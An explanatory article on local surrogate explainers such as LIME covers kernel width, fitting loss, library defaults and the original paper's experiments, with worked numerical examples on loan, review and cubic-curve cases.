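# Local surrogate explanations of black-box models: the model class, the fitting loss and the locality kernel

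## Fitting a simple model to a complex one

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model, such as a short weighted list of features or a few if-then rules, fitted to the outputs of a more complicated model around one particular input. It is meant to explain the complicated model's output for that input. A bank might use one to tell a refused applicant which parts of her application counted against her. A doctor might use one to see which symptoms in a patient's record raised the predicted probability of flu.

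The complex model is the black-box model, f for short. A model is treated as a black box when one uses only its inputs and outputs, not what happens in between. The usual examples are deep neural networks and random forests, which pool the predictions of hundreds or thousands of decision trees. A one-line formula would also be a black box to anyone outside the company that kept it secret. If f sorts inputs into classes, its output f(x) for an input x is normally the probability of one class, such as "approve".

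Post hoc explanation of a black-box model f begins after its developers have trained it for accuracy. Someone queries f and fits a second model, the surrogate g, to its outputs. The fit doesn't use the true labels, so g describes what f does, whether or not f is correct. If f gives low scores to everyone from one postcode, a good surrogate for an applicant from that postcode will include the postcode, even if the scores are unjust or inaccurate.

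The alternative to a surrogate is to train a readable model in the first place. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for keeping the explanation separate from the model. Developers can then use whatever model predicts best and replace it later without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and a statistician and a layman can get different explanations of the same prediction. A surrogate only approximates the model, so it cannot meet a legal or ethical demand for an exact explanation, and they conceded that a black box may be unacceptable in such cases. They also conceded that a readable model may be preferable where it predicts just as well.

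The surrogate is also too simple to copy the black-box model f everywhere. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, give this as the reason for working locally, since a simple model can stay close to f only if it has less of f to reproduce. For example, a short list of words may well cover what a sentiment classifier does with one sentence and slight variations of it, though no such list covers everything the classifier does with English.

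### Features a reader can understand

The inputs of f are often useless for explanation. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, and an image classifier works on pixels. Builders of surrogates therefore also describe the input in an interpretable representation, most often a row of 0s and 1s, where 1 marks a feature that the explained input has. Sokol and Flach (2020) examined how this coding works for text, images and tables in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*.

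Text is the easy case. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which splits into seven pieces and is therefore represented by seven 1s. Changing the first and sixth digits to 0 removes "For" and "channel!", leaving "Christmas Song visit my ;)". Such an altered copy is called a perturbation, and the next step is to run f on it and record the output. Molnar lists five perturbations of the comment. His classifier gives a spam probability of 0.99 to the two that keep "channel!" and 0.17 to the three that lack it, so the explanation will probably link that word to spam.

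A loan application takes more work because an income cannot be deleted. Suppose an applicant earns 28,000 a year, owes 12,000 and started her present job last year, and f gives her a 0.20 probability of approval. The person building the surrogate first divides income into ranges, such as below 20,000, from 20,000 to 35,000, and above 35,000. The income digit is 1 for any application in her range and 0 for any other.

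An income of 30,000 therefore gets a 1, while 15,000 and 90,000 both get a 0. Sokol and Flach object to this merging because f may treat the two incomes very differently and the surrogate cannot distinguish them. Converting a 0 back into a complete application also requires a random draw, since the software has to pick one of the other ranges and then a figure inside it. Text needs no such draw because each row of digits corresponds to exactly one version of the sentence.

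A given representation cannot express everything f does. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which a list of present or absent image patches cannot express.

### The objective

Once the representation is in place, fitting a surrogate is an optimisation problem. Ribeiro and colleagues first stated it in the following form when they introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method of this family:

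choose g in G to minimise L(f, g, pi_x) + Omega(g)

Here G is the model class, the set of simple models to choose from, and g is a member of G. The fitting loss L increases as f and g disagree more. The locality kernel pi_x weights each perturbation by its closeness to x. Omega(g) measures how complicated g is, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of features with non-zero weight.

The model class determines whether the explanation consists of weights, a decision tree or rules. The loss determines how much each disagreement between the simple model and f counts. If the two models give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, a squared loss on the probabilities treats the difference as a small error, whereas a loss on approve-or-refuse labels with a cut-off at 0.5 treats it as a complete error. The kernel determines where agreement matters, and so which part of f's behaviour the explanation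 describes.

Software cannot compare f and g on every possible input, so it draws a sample of perturbations and computes L on those. The neighbourhood, meaning the inputs that effectively count, depends on both how the software draws the perturbations and how the kernel weights them. Drawing only close copies and weighting them equally also gives a local surrogate. Poyiadzi and colleagues regard the neighbourhood as the critical choice because it fixes the meaning of the explanation. In their example, a customer whose application a bank refused wants to know how she differs from similar customers whose applications it accepted, while a regulator wants to find discrimination in the same model. They need different information from f, so a single default neighbourhood is unlikely to suit both.

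Without Omega, the fit would favour the most complex member of G, because extra features or branches can only lower the loss on the sample. Omega can add a penalty for each unit of complexity or set a hard limit. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) uses a penalty per rule. It fits rule lists to true labels rather than to a black box, but the same arithmetic applies. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, an added rule must reduce the error rate by more than one percentage point to improve the total score. Always giving the more common of two answers is wrong at most half the time, so the best list has at most 50 rules. With a hard limit, Omega is zero up to, say, ten features and infinite beyond that. Molnar notes that LIME in practice minimises only the loss, and the user sets the number of features beforehand.

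Researchers have since varied nearly every part of this method. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists more than a dozen variants for tabular data alone, including some with other kernels and surrogate models. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that when any method divides a prediction among features, the resulting numbers have meaning only relative to the choices behind them, so those choices should be published with the numbers.

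### Three surrogates for one loan

A sparse linear model is a weighted sum in which only a few features have non-zero weight. For the applicant above it might be:

g = 0.66 − 0.21 × (income from 20,000 to 35,000) − 0.25 × (debt above 10,000)

Each bracket is 1 or 0. Both are 1 for her, so g comes to 0.20, the same as f. Her short time in the job has weight zero, so it drops out. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) explain in *bLIMEy* that the weight on a range is the effect of being inside it compared with being outside it. She therefore cannot conclude from the −0.21 that earning more would help, because "outside" includes incomes below 20,000.

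A small decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions:

```
debt above 10,000?
   no:   0.55
   yes:  income from 20,000 to 35,000?
            yes:  0.20
            no:   0.41
```

Each end point holds the average output of f for the perturbations that reach it. In this tree, income affects the output only for people with large debts. The linear model cannot express this because it subtracts 0.21 for income whatever the debt. Ribeiro and colleagues show the same limit with a neural network that rates "This is not bad." as positive. Their linear explanation gives positive weight to "not" and to "bad", although only the two words together produce the rating.

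A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the output:

```
if debt above 10,000 and income from 20,000 to 35,000, then refuse
else if debt above 10,000 and under two years in the job, then refuse
else approve
```

The list copies only f's labels, so she can't tell from it whether f was close to approving her, but she can read off a complete condition for refusal. Angelino and colleagues point out that any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree and vice versa, so the two classes differ more in length and layout than in what they can express.

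None of the three is best in general. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes the difficulty of making a surrogate that is simple enough to read but has the capacity to follow the local decision boundary, the border between inputs that f puts in different classes. A linear model follows a straight boundary well but a winding one badly. A deep enough tree can follow either, but few people will want to read a tree that deep.

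### Weighted least squares

For linear surrogates the usual fitting loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = sum over all perturbations z of pi_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z'))²

Here z is the perturbation in the form that f accepts and z' is its row of 0s and 1s. The loss squares the gap between the two models' outputs on each perturbation, multiplies it by the kernel weight, and sums the results. The fitted feature weights are the ones that make this total smallest. A common kernel is pi_x(z) = exp(−D²/sigma²), where D is the distance between x and z, and sigma, the kernel width, sets how fast the kernel weight falls with distance.

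To see what the kernel weights do, we can vary the applicant's income while holding her debt and job fixed, with sigma set to 20,000. The surrogate has a constant and one weight, for whether income falls inside her range.

| Income | Inside her range | Output of f | Kernel weight | Output of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 (the applicant) | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 38,000 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
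| 68,000 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

With a single 0/1 feature, the best constant is the weighted average of f over the rows with a 0, here 0.41. The best weight is the average of f over the rows with a 1 minus that constant, which is 0.20 − 0.41 = −0.21. If all three rows counted equally, the constant would be 0.65 and the weight −0.45. Counting the distant copy in full therefore makes income look more than twice as important, even though the outputs of f are the same.

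### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the outputs of f on a stated set of inputs. One measure is the weighted squared error itself, which is zero for a perfect copy but hard to compare between problems. R² puts it on a common scale:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between f and g) / (sum of squared gaps between f and its own average)

An R² of 1 means that g agrees perfectly with f, and 0 means that g does no better than a constant equal to f's average. When f and g output labels, the natural measure is the share of inputs on which they agree.

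A claim of fidelity has to state the set of inputs it covers. On the three rows above, the surrogate has an R² of 0.82 if the kernel weights are applied to both sums of squares and the mean, and 0.08 if every row counts equally. With a cut-off at 0.5, its label matches f's on two of the three rows. All of these figures are correct, and "high fidelity" without a stated set of inputs could refer to any of them. They also come from the rows used to fit the surrogate, so fresh perturbations would be a harder test.

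Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes slightly. This could be the input, a setting such as the kernel width, or the sampling seed, which is the number that starts the random draw of perturbations. An explanation is unstable to changes in the input if, for example, two nearly identical applicants get different reasons. *Green LIME* (2025) defines instability as different results from repeated runs and traces it to the random sampling. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but the explanation still depends on which perturbations that seed produced. Stability also does not imply fidelity, since a surrogate that gave every applicant the same two reasons would be perfectly stable but nearly worthless as an account of the model.

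A global surrogate is a simple model fitted to f over the whole data distribution, with no locality kernel. Politecnico di Torino (2024) teaches a procedure that uses f's training data, or new data with the same distribution, as the inputs. A global surrogate describes f's behaviour in general rather than around one input, as a local surrogate does, so it may be wrong about a particular applicant even if its average fidelity is high.

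## LIME: a sparse linear model fitted to weighted samples

LIME combines the weighted squared error and the exponential kernel with a linear surrogate of at most K features. Ribeiro and colleagues turned these choices into a procedure that explains one output of f as follows:

1. Describe the input as a row of 1s, one for each word, image patch or value range it contains.
2. Draw N perturbations. For each one, pick at random how many of the 1s to keep, then pick which ones, and set the rest to 0.
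3. Turn each row back into a text or an image, run f on it and record the output.
4. Give each perturbation the weight exp(−D²/sigma²), where D is cosine distance for text and ordinary straight-line distance for images.
5. Select K features with a method called Lasso.
6. Fit the weights of those K features by weighted least squares.

If f has more than two classes, the procedure treats each class separately. Its running time depends on N and on how long f takes to make a prediction, but not on the size of the training set. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 perturbations. Explaining a prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took them about ten minutes.

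Step 5 selects features with lasso because the limit of K features makes the exact problem intractable. Features can matter in combination, so finding the best K means comparing every possible set, and a document with 200 different words has about 22 quadrillion sets of ten. Lasso is least squares with an added penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of less useful features to exactly zero. LIME starts with a penalty so strong that every weight is zero and relaxes it until K features have nonzero weights. This is fast but doesn't guarantee the best set. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected features, so step 6 refits them without it.

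### A four-word review by hand

Suppose a film review reads "Slow start, brilliant ending", and a sentiment classifier f gives it a 0.70 probability of being positive. We want an explanation that uses two words, so K is 2, and we set sigma to 0.5. The table lists the review and six perturbations of it, with made-up outputs for f. For rows of 0s and 1s, the cosine distance from the full review is 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept.

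| Text sent to f | Row | Distance | Kernel weight | Output of f | Output of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow start brilliant ending | 1111 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| start brilliant ending | 0111 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| slow start ending | 1101 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| slow start brilliant | 1110 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| brilliant ending | 0011 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
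| slow start | 1100 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| ending | 0001 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Lasso chooses two words before the last column is calculated. With a penalty above about 1.4 per unit of weight, all four words have weight zero. As the penalty falls, "brilliant" gets a nonzero weight at about 1.4, "slow" at about 0.8, and a third word only at 0.06. Lasso therefore picks "brilliant" and "slow", which are also the best of the six possible pairs. At a penalty of 0.4, their Lasso weights would be 0.37 and −0.12, both too close to zero.

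The refit looks for a constant c, a weight a for "slow" and a weight b for "brilliant". At the least-squares solution, the weighted gaps between f and g cancel out over all seven rows, over the four rows with "slow", and over the four rows with "brilliant". That gives three equations:

```
all rows:                5.58c + 3.57a + 3.57b = 3.34
rows with "slow":        3.57c + 3.57a + 1.93b = 1.66
rows with "brilliant":   3.57c + 1.93a + 3.57b = 2.85
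```

The numbers on the left are sums of kernel weights. For example, 5.58 is the total for all rows and 1.93 is the total for the two rows that contain both words. The numbers on the right are the outputs of f, multiplied by their kernel weights and added up. The solution is:

g = 0.44 − 0.24 × (slow) + 0.49 × (brilliant)

The weighted R² is 0.99. The two models differ most on "ending", where f gives 0.50 and g gives 0.44, and that row has the smallest kernel weight.

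A word's weight in such an explanation predicts how the output will change if the word is removed. Here g predicts that the review without "slow" will score 0.93, and f gives it 0.91. LIME's developers describe the same kind of check in a blog post stored with the library's code, which uithub reproduces. Their random forest sorted newsgroup messages into "atheism" and "Christianity", and it gave one message a 0.57 probability of "atheism". LIME gave the words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should have lowered the probability to 0.31. They report that the forest's new output was close to that.

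### Text, images and tables

The 2016 paper describes LIME for text and images. The library that Ribeiro published alongside it also handles tables. The text, image and table versions differ mainly in what a 0 stands for in the linear model's binary inputs.

For text, a 0 removes every occurrence of a word. If a review uses "good" three times, one feature covers all three. If f is sensitive to word order, the user can switch to one feature per position, and the library then replaces each removed word with a dummy word.

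For images, the features are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the patches whose feature value was 0. By default, the library instead fills each of these patches with its own average colour. This alters the image less, but a nearly uniform patch hardly changes. Snow filled with its average colour is still white, so a classifier that relies on snow may give almost the same output, and LIME may give the snow little weight.

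LIME's procedure is most complicated for tables. Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the library's code for tables, first cuts each numeric column at its quartiles, so that each of the four bins holds about a quarter of the training data. In the loan example, these bins would replace the income ranges chosen by hand. The user can instead ask for ten bins, or for bins that take the true labels into account.

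To make a perturbation, the code draws a bin for each column according to how common the bins are in the training data, then picks a number inside that bin. It draws the columns independently, so it can combine an age of 19 with thirty years in the same job. The draws also don't depend on the applicant's values. Each column has about a one in four chance of landing in her bin, so with ten columns a typical perturbation matches her on two or three. Any locality in the explanation must therefore come from the 0/1 coding and the kernel.

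If the user switches the bins off, the code draws numeric values from a normal distribution centred on the average of the training data or, optionally, on the applicant's values. The repository's list of planned improvements includes better ways to sample around a row and better alternatives to bins.

The tabular version also needs the training data, or at least its summary statistics. Someone who can only query a bank's model would have to find substitute data, and the bins and perturbations would depend on that substitute.

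### What the library does by default

The defaults matter because many users never change them. The text column below comes from an older version of the official LIME reference, and the other two come from the code.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Perturbations | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
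| Features in the explanation | 10 | no effective limit | 10 |

The three widths aren't comparable because each version measures distance differently. For images, the limit on features is 100,000, far more than the number of patches, so the surrogate isn't sparse. The software selects the five strongest patches only when it draws the picture.

The code departs from the paper in several other places. The first is feature selection, where Lasso is only an option. By default, if the user asks for six features or fewer, the library adds them one at a time, each time taking the one that most improves the fit. If the user asks for more, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. On the film review, adding words one at a time selects "brilliant" and then "slow", as Lasso did.

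The library also does the final fit differently, using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty pulls the weights toward zero but seldom makes any exactly zero. On the seven rows of the film review, it would shrink the weight of "brilliant" from 0.49 to 0.29 and that of "slow" from −0.24 to −0.17, mostly because the sample is so small. Repeating the same rows until there are about 5,000 brings the weights back to 0.49 and −0.24, because the loss grows with the number of rows and the penalty does not. The penalty can still matter in a large sample if the kernel gives nearly all the perturbations a weight close to zero.

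The library also adds a constant to the surrogate. The formula in the paper has none, so its output for a row of 0s is always zero. Refitting the two words without a constant changes the explanation of the review a good deal. "Brilliant" gets a weight of 0.77 and "slow" gets +0.05, as if "slow" were slightly positive, because the weights now have to account for the base level of 0.44 as well as the differences between rows.

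For images, the library generates perturbations by keeping each patch with probability 1/2, whereas the paper's method first picks how many patches to keep. With fifty patches, the library nearly always keeps about half of them. The surrogate is therefore fitted to very few images with only one or two patches missing, which are the closest to the original. An image with half its patches gets a kernel weight of about 0.50.

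Finally, the code for images and tables takes the square root of the paper's kernel:

weight = √exp(−D²/width²) = exp(−D²/(2 × width²))

To give the same weights, the paper's sigma must therefore be √2 (about 1.41) times the library's "width". The default width for tables corresponds to a sigma of about 1.06 × √(number of columns).

That default is wide. When two rows of 0s and 1s differ in m columns, the squared distance between them is m, so the weight depends only on the share of columns that differ. An application that falls outside the applicant's bin in every column still gets a weight of 0.41. With the same width, the paper's formula would give 0.17.

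Secondary sources give other figures for the kernel width. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the tabular explainer, defaults to 25, the library's value for text. RapidMiner's *Local Interpretation (LIME)*, the documentation of a commercial tool, attributes a rule of 0.2 × √(number of attributes) to LIME. The library's own description of the image explainer mentions the rule for tables, although the code sets the width to 0.25.

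For a table with 16 columns, the default kernel width would be 3 in the library, 25 in DIANNA and 0.8 under RapidMiner's rule. With the library's kernel and distance, an application that differs in every column would get a weight of 0.41, 0.99 or less than 0.00001, respectively, so DIANNA's default would make the fit almost unweighted. Someone who reports that they "used LIME with default settings" specifies the neighbourhood only if they also name the software.

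### Does it find the features the model uses?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on two models they could read, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, trained to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They limited each model to ten words per review and knew which words it used, so they could count how many of them appeared in LIME's ten-word explanations. The book and DVD datasets each had 1,600 training reviews and 400 test reviews. LIME drew 15,000 perturbations per review.

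On average, LIME's explanations contained more than 90% of the words that the model used, for both models and both datasets. A greedy method, which repeatedly deletes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse than LIME on the decision tree. Deleting one word often doesn't change a tree's output, so the greedy method gets no signal, whereas LIME deletes many words at once.

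This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words when a short explanation exists, but weaker evidence about fidelity in general. Recall falls only when LIME misses a word, so if the tree used four words for some review, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100%. The score also doesn't measure whether the weights have the right sign and size. A model that uses ten words is also much easier to explain than a deep network.

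*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) later supplied some of the missing theory for LIME's default text code, without feature selection. If f is a linear model, LIME's weight for a word is approximately the word's coefficient in f times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in this document and rare in others. The weights are therefore also about the right size. For simple decision trees, the paper proves that LIME gives large weights to the words that determine the prediction.

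The same analysis shows that the explanation is linear in f, so the explanation of an average of models is the average of their explanations. For example, the explanation of a random forest that averages its trees' outputs is the average of the trees' explanations. If the forest has hundreds of trees, that average may have no short list of important words.

The 2016 paper also used simulated users. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. They called a prediction of f untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed, and then checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed as well. For all four kinds of black-box model they tried, LIME scored higher than the greedy method, random lists of words, and a method based on the gradient of a global approximation. This test measures fidelity more closely than the recall test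 does because the surrogate has to predict the joint effect of removing several features. However, the simulated user, unlike a real one, knows exactly which features to distrust.

A second simulation used pairs of random forests trained and validated on data with ten planted misleading features. The forests in each pair were within 0.1% of each other in validation accuracy, but at least 5% apart on test data where the misleading features no longer helped. The simulated user rejected the forest that relied more on the planted features. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's.

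### The newsgroup classifier

The best-known demonstration of LIME uses newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine classifier to tell the two topics apart. It was right on 94.0% of the test messages, but LIME's explanation of one prediction consisted largely of header words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class.

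To see how much this mattered, they collected 819 web pages about each of the two subjects. The same classifier was right on only 57.3% of them, not much better than a coin toss. They then trained a second classifier after removing many of the suspicious features by hand. It did worse on the newsgroup messages and better on the web pages:

| Classifier | Newsgroup test messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
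| Trained on the original data | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by test accuracy would pick the worse one. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose between them after seeing a six-word explanation for each of six messages. Each condition had 100 participants, who had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in every condition, and did better with LIME than with the greedy method.

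So readers can use explanations to notice a fault that test accuracy hides. But the greedy method's explanations also worked well, so the result is not specific to LIME. No group saw the messages without explanations, which makes it hard to tell how much the explanations helped. A layman could also recognise this fault easily, since "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with God. If the classifier had relied on a plausible but unreliable word, people would have had less reason to object.

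In a follow-up, ten workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each looked at ten explanations and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker's deletions. Two more rounds, with five new people for each classifier, produced 50 and then 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose on average, although the workers didn't know that the web pages existed. Each person spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took under eleven minutes on average. Accuracy rose more when the SP-LIME algorithm chose a varied set of messages to explain than when the messages were chosen at random.

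This is the more convincing of the two results because it measures the accuracy of a new model on independent data, rather than a choice between two options. However, the original classifier had an unusually large number of bad features to find.

### Huskies and wolves

For the last experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

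They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

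| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The result in the second row is strong for such a small study. Three independent evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had found the cause. All but two students had found it after seeing the explanations.

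The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Every student saw the same bad classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped them distinguish good models from bad ones or just made them more suspicious. A comparison with a good classifier would have settled this. There was also no group that answered the questions twice without explanations, and some students might have suspected that the classifier relied on snow just from seeing the picture of the husky again.

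### The limits Ribeiro and colleagues gave

The paper names two limits of the method. One is that the interpretable representation may be unable to express the cause of a prediction, as with the sepia photographs. More perturbations don't help in that case because none of them changes only the property that f responds to.

The other limit is the linear model class. The argument for LIME depends on f being roughly linear near the input, which it may not be. Suppose f gives 0.9 when exactly one of two words is present and 0.1 when both or neither are. If the four combinations have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is a constant 0.5, with a coefficient of zero for each word. Both words would then appear irrelevant in the explanation, although they alone determine the output of f.

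Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbations and showing the result to the user. The LIME library computes a weighted R² for each explanation. In the two-word example it would be 0, a clear sign of a poor fit. They also suggest using this measure to choose between model classes, for example by switching to a decision tree when a linear model fits badly, but they left this to future work.

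A low R² can reveal a poor fit within the chosen representation, but a high R² doesn't show that the representation can capture what the model relies on. A surrogate may predict very well how the model's output changes when patches turn grey, yet fail to show that the model labels the photograph "retro" because of its colour.

The paper describes LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because of the kernel weights. This claim fits poorly with later reports that repeated runs gave different results. The paper leaves open how many perturbations an explanation needs.

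## How kernel width changes a LIME explanation

Changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a feature's weight, so the same feature seems to raise the output at one width and lower it at another. We can see how this happens in a curve with a single input, because we can calculate its best surrogate exactly.

### A cubic curve explained at zero

Suppose we explain f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0 with a straight line. The line uses the raw value of x, as LIME does for tables when the user turns off binning. The curve falls between −1 and 1 and rises everywhere else, and its slope at zero is −3. We draw samples evenly from −6 to 6 and give each one the weight exp(−x²/sigma²).

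The samples and weights are symmetric around zero, and f(−x) = −f(x), so the best line passes through the origin. Its slope b minimises the weighted sum of (f(x) − bx)², which gives:

b = (weighted average of x × f(x)) / (weighted average of x²)

= (weighted average of x⁴) / (weighted average of x²) − 3

If sigma is well below 6, the weighted samples follow a normal distribution with variance sigma²/2. For that distribution, the average of x² is sigma²/2 and the average of x⁴ is 3 × sigma⁴/4. The slope is therefore:

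b = 1.5 × sigma² − 3

Without a kernel, the averages of x² and x⁴ are 6²/3 = 12 and 6⁴/5 = 259.2, so the slope b is 259.2/12 − 3 = 18.6. The weighted R² is b² times the average of x², divided by the average of f(x)².

| Sigma | Slope of the surrogate | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.63 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −1.50 | 0.60 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +3.00 | 0.27 |
| no kernel | +18.6 | 0.80 |

Depending on the width, a reader would conclude that raising x lowers the output, does nothing, or raises it steeply. The R² is little help in choosing between these answers. It falls from 0.99 to 0 and then climbs again, and the line with no kernel reaches 0.80 because it follows the steep outer parts of the curve. Between −1 and 1, the same line has an R² of about −75, so it fits far worse there than a constant. Checking that the surrogate matches f at the explained input doesn't help either, because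 every line in the table gives exactly f(0) = 0.

All of these slopes are calculated correctly. The first describes small changes around zero, and the last describes the trend over the whole range. In a similar figure in Molnar's chapter *LIME*, three kernel widths give three different effects at x = 1.6, and Molnar asks which should count as the true one. The answer depends on how large a change in x the explanation is meant to cover.

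### Samples and weights together make the neighbourhood

A region without samples contributes nothing to the fit whatever its kernel weight, so the influence of a perturbation z is proportional to a product:

(probability of drawing z) × (kernel weight of z)

*s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) and *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) both prove that building the weights into the sampling distribution leaves the expected loss unchanged. In the cubic example, drawing x from a normal distribution with variance sigma²/2 and weighting every sample equally gives the same line, apart from sampling noise.

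Moving the samples can change an explanation as much as changing the width. Suppose we keep f, the explained input 0 and a sigma of 1, but draw the samples from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying that distribution by the kernel gives a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/3, so the neighbourhood of 0 is now centred on 1. The slope is +1.0 instead of −1.5. This can happen in LIME for tables with the bins off, because by default it draws samples around the average of the training data.

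With the bins on, the kernel has little effect. In a table with ten columns and four equally likely bins per column, an unweighted perturbation matches the applicant's bin in 25% of columns on average. Weighting with the library's default width, 0.75 × √10 or about 2.4, raises this average to only 27%. A width of about 0.39 would raise it to 90%, but the kernel would then give high weights to applications that the software almost never draws. Out of 5,000 perturbations, we would expect only 0.15 to match her in nine or more columns.

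Tan and colleagues make the same objection about images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found that the typical distance between an image and its perturbations was about 0.7 times the length of the image's vector of pixel values. They also give an equivalent way to draw perturbations that needs no weights and keeps each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/sigma²)). With a sigma of 0.25, this removes about one patch in nine million, so nearly every perturbation is identical to the original image.

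That last figure applies to their formula, which uses the straight-line distance between rows of 0s and 1s. The library's image explainer uses cosine distance, under which a width of 0.25 is quite wide.

### When an important feature disappears

The first mathematical analysis of how the width affects LIME's coefficients came from Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*. They chose the easiest case, a linear f, on the grounds that a method that fails there is unlikely to do better on a complicated model. They made four other simplifying assumptions:

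- Each column of a perturbation comes independently from a normal distribution with mean mu and standard deviation s.
- The surrogate's features are 0/1 marks for whether a value falls in the same bin as the explained one.
- The weights are exp(−D²/(2w²)), where D is the distance between the actual inputs and w is the width in the library's convention, so sigma is 1.41 × w.
- The fit has no penalty and no feature selection.

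As in the cubic example, the neighbourhood is a product of two bell curves. In each column it is normal, with a mean that lies between the explained value x and the average of the data:

m = (w² × mu + s² × x) / (w² + s²)

If f changes by a for each unit of the column, then with enough samples the surrogate's coefficient for that column is:

coefficient = a × (−theta) / (alpha × (1 − alpha))

Here alpha is the share of the neighbourhood inside the bin. The quantity −theta is the average over the neighbourhood of (value − m) × (0/1 mark). The fraction simplifies to a difference between two averages, so we can also write:

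coefficient = a × (average value inside the bin − average value outside it)

The coefficient is proportional to a, the partial derivative of f, so LIME passes the basic test of giving a coefficient of zero to a column that f ignores. The error from using only n perturbations shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many perturbations halve it. Even with unlimited perturbations, the surrogate's prediction at the explained input generally differs from f's.

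The multiplier on a causes the difficulty because it depends on the width and on where the explained value lies in its bin. Suppose a column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the explained value is 0.5. With quartile bins, that value falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67.

| Width w | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.19 × a |
| 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.13 × a |
| no kernel | +0.43 × a |

At a small width, most of the neighbours outside the bin have values above 0.67, so being inside means having a lower value than they do. At a large width, most of the outside values are below 0, and being inside means having a higher one. The coefficient vanishes in between, when the centre of the neighbourhood coincides with the midpoint of the bin. For a bin from q1 to q2, this happens at:

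w² = s² × (2x − q1 − q2) / (q1 + q2 − 2mu)

The right-hand side must be positive, so the bin's midpoint must lie between the explained value and the data's average. With quartile bins and normally distributed data, about 24% of values meet this condition, all of them in the two middle bins.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect with f = 10 × x1 − 10 × x2 and eight unused columns. With a width of 1 and 10,000 perturbations, LIME gave x1 and x2 coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although f depends equally strongly on both. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 vanished while that of x1 remained, so a user would have concluded that x2 played no part. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients, and this advice seems right even for widths at which no coefficient vanishes.

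### What changes in the default code

The library's default weights for tables, by contrast, depend only on how many columns fall outside the bins of the input being explained. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) repeated the analysis with these weights for any bounded f.

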